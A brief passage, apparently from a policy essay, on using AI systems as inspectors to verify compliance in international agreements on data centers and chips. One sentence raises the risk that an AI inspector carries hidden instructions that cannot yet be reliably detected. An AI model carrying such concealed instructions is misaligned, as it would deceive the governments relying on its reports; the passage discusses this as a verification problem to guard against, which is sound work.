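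Inspection is a more promising use. Unlike a human, an AI inspector could examine a data center's records, report only whether the company had broken the rules, and then delete what it had seen. Both governments would have to check the inspector's software and hardware for hidden instructions, and nobody can yet do this reliably for a large AI model. But simpler programs could do some of the work, such as comparing a chip's activity with what its owner has declared. These programs do not require AGI, so governments could develop them first and use them to monitor a limited agreement.
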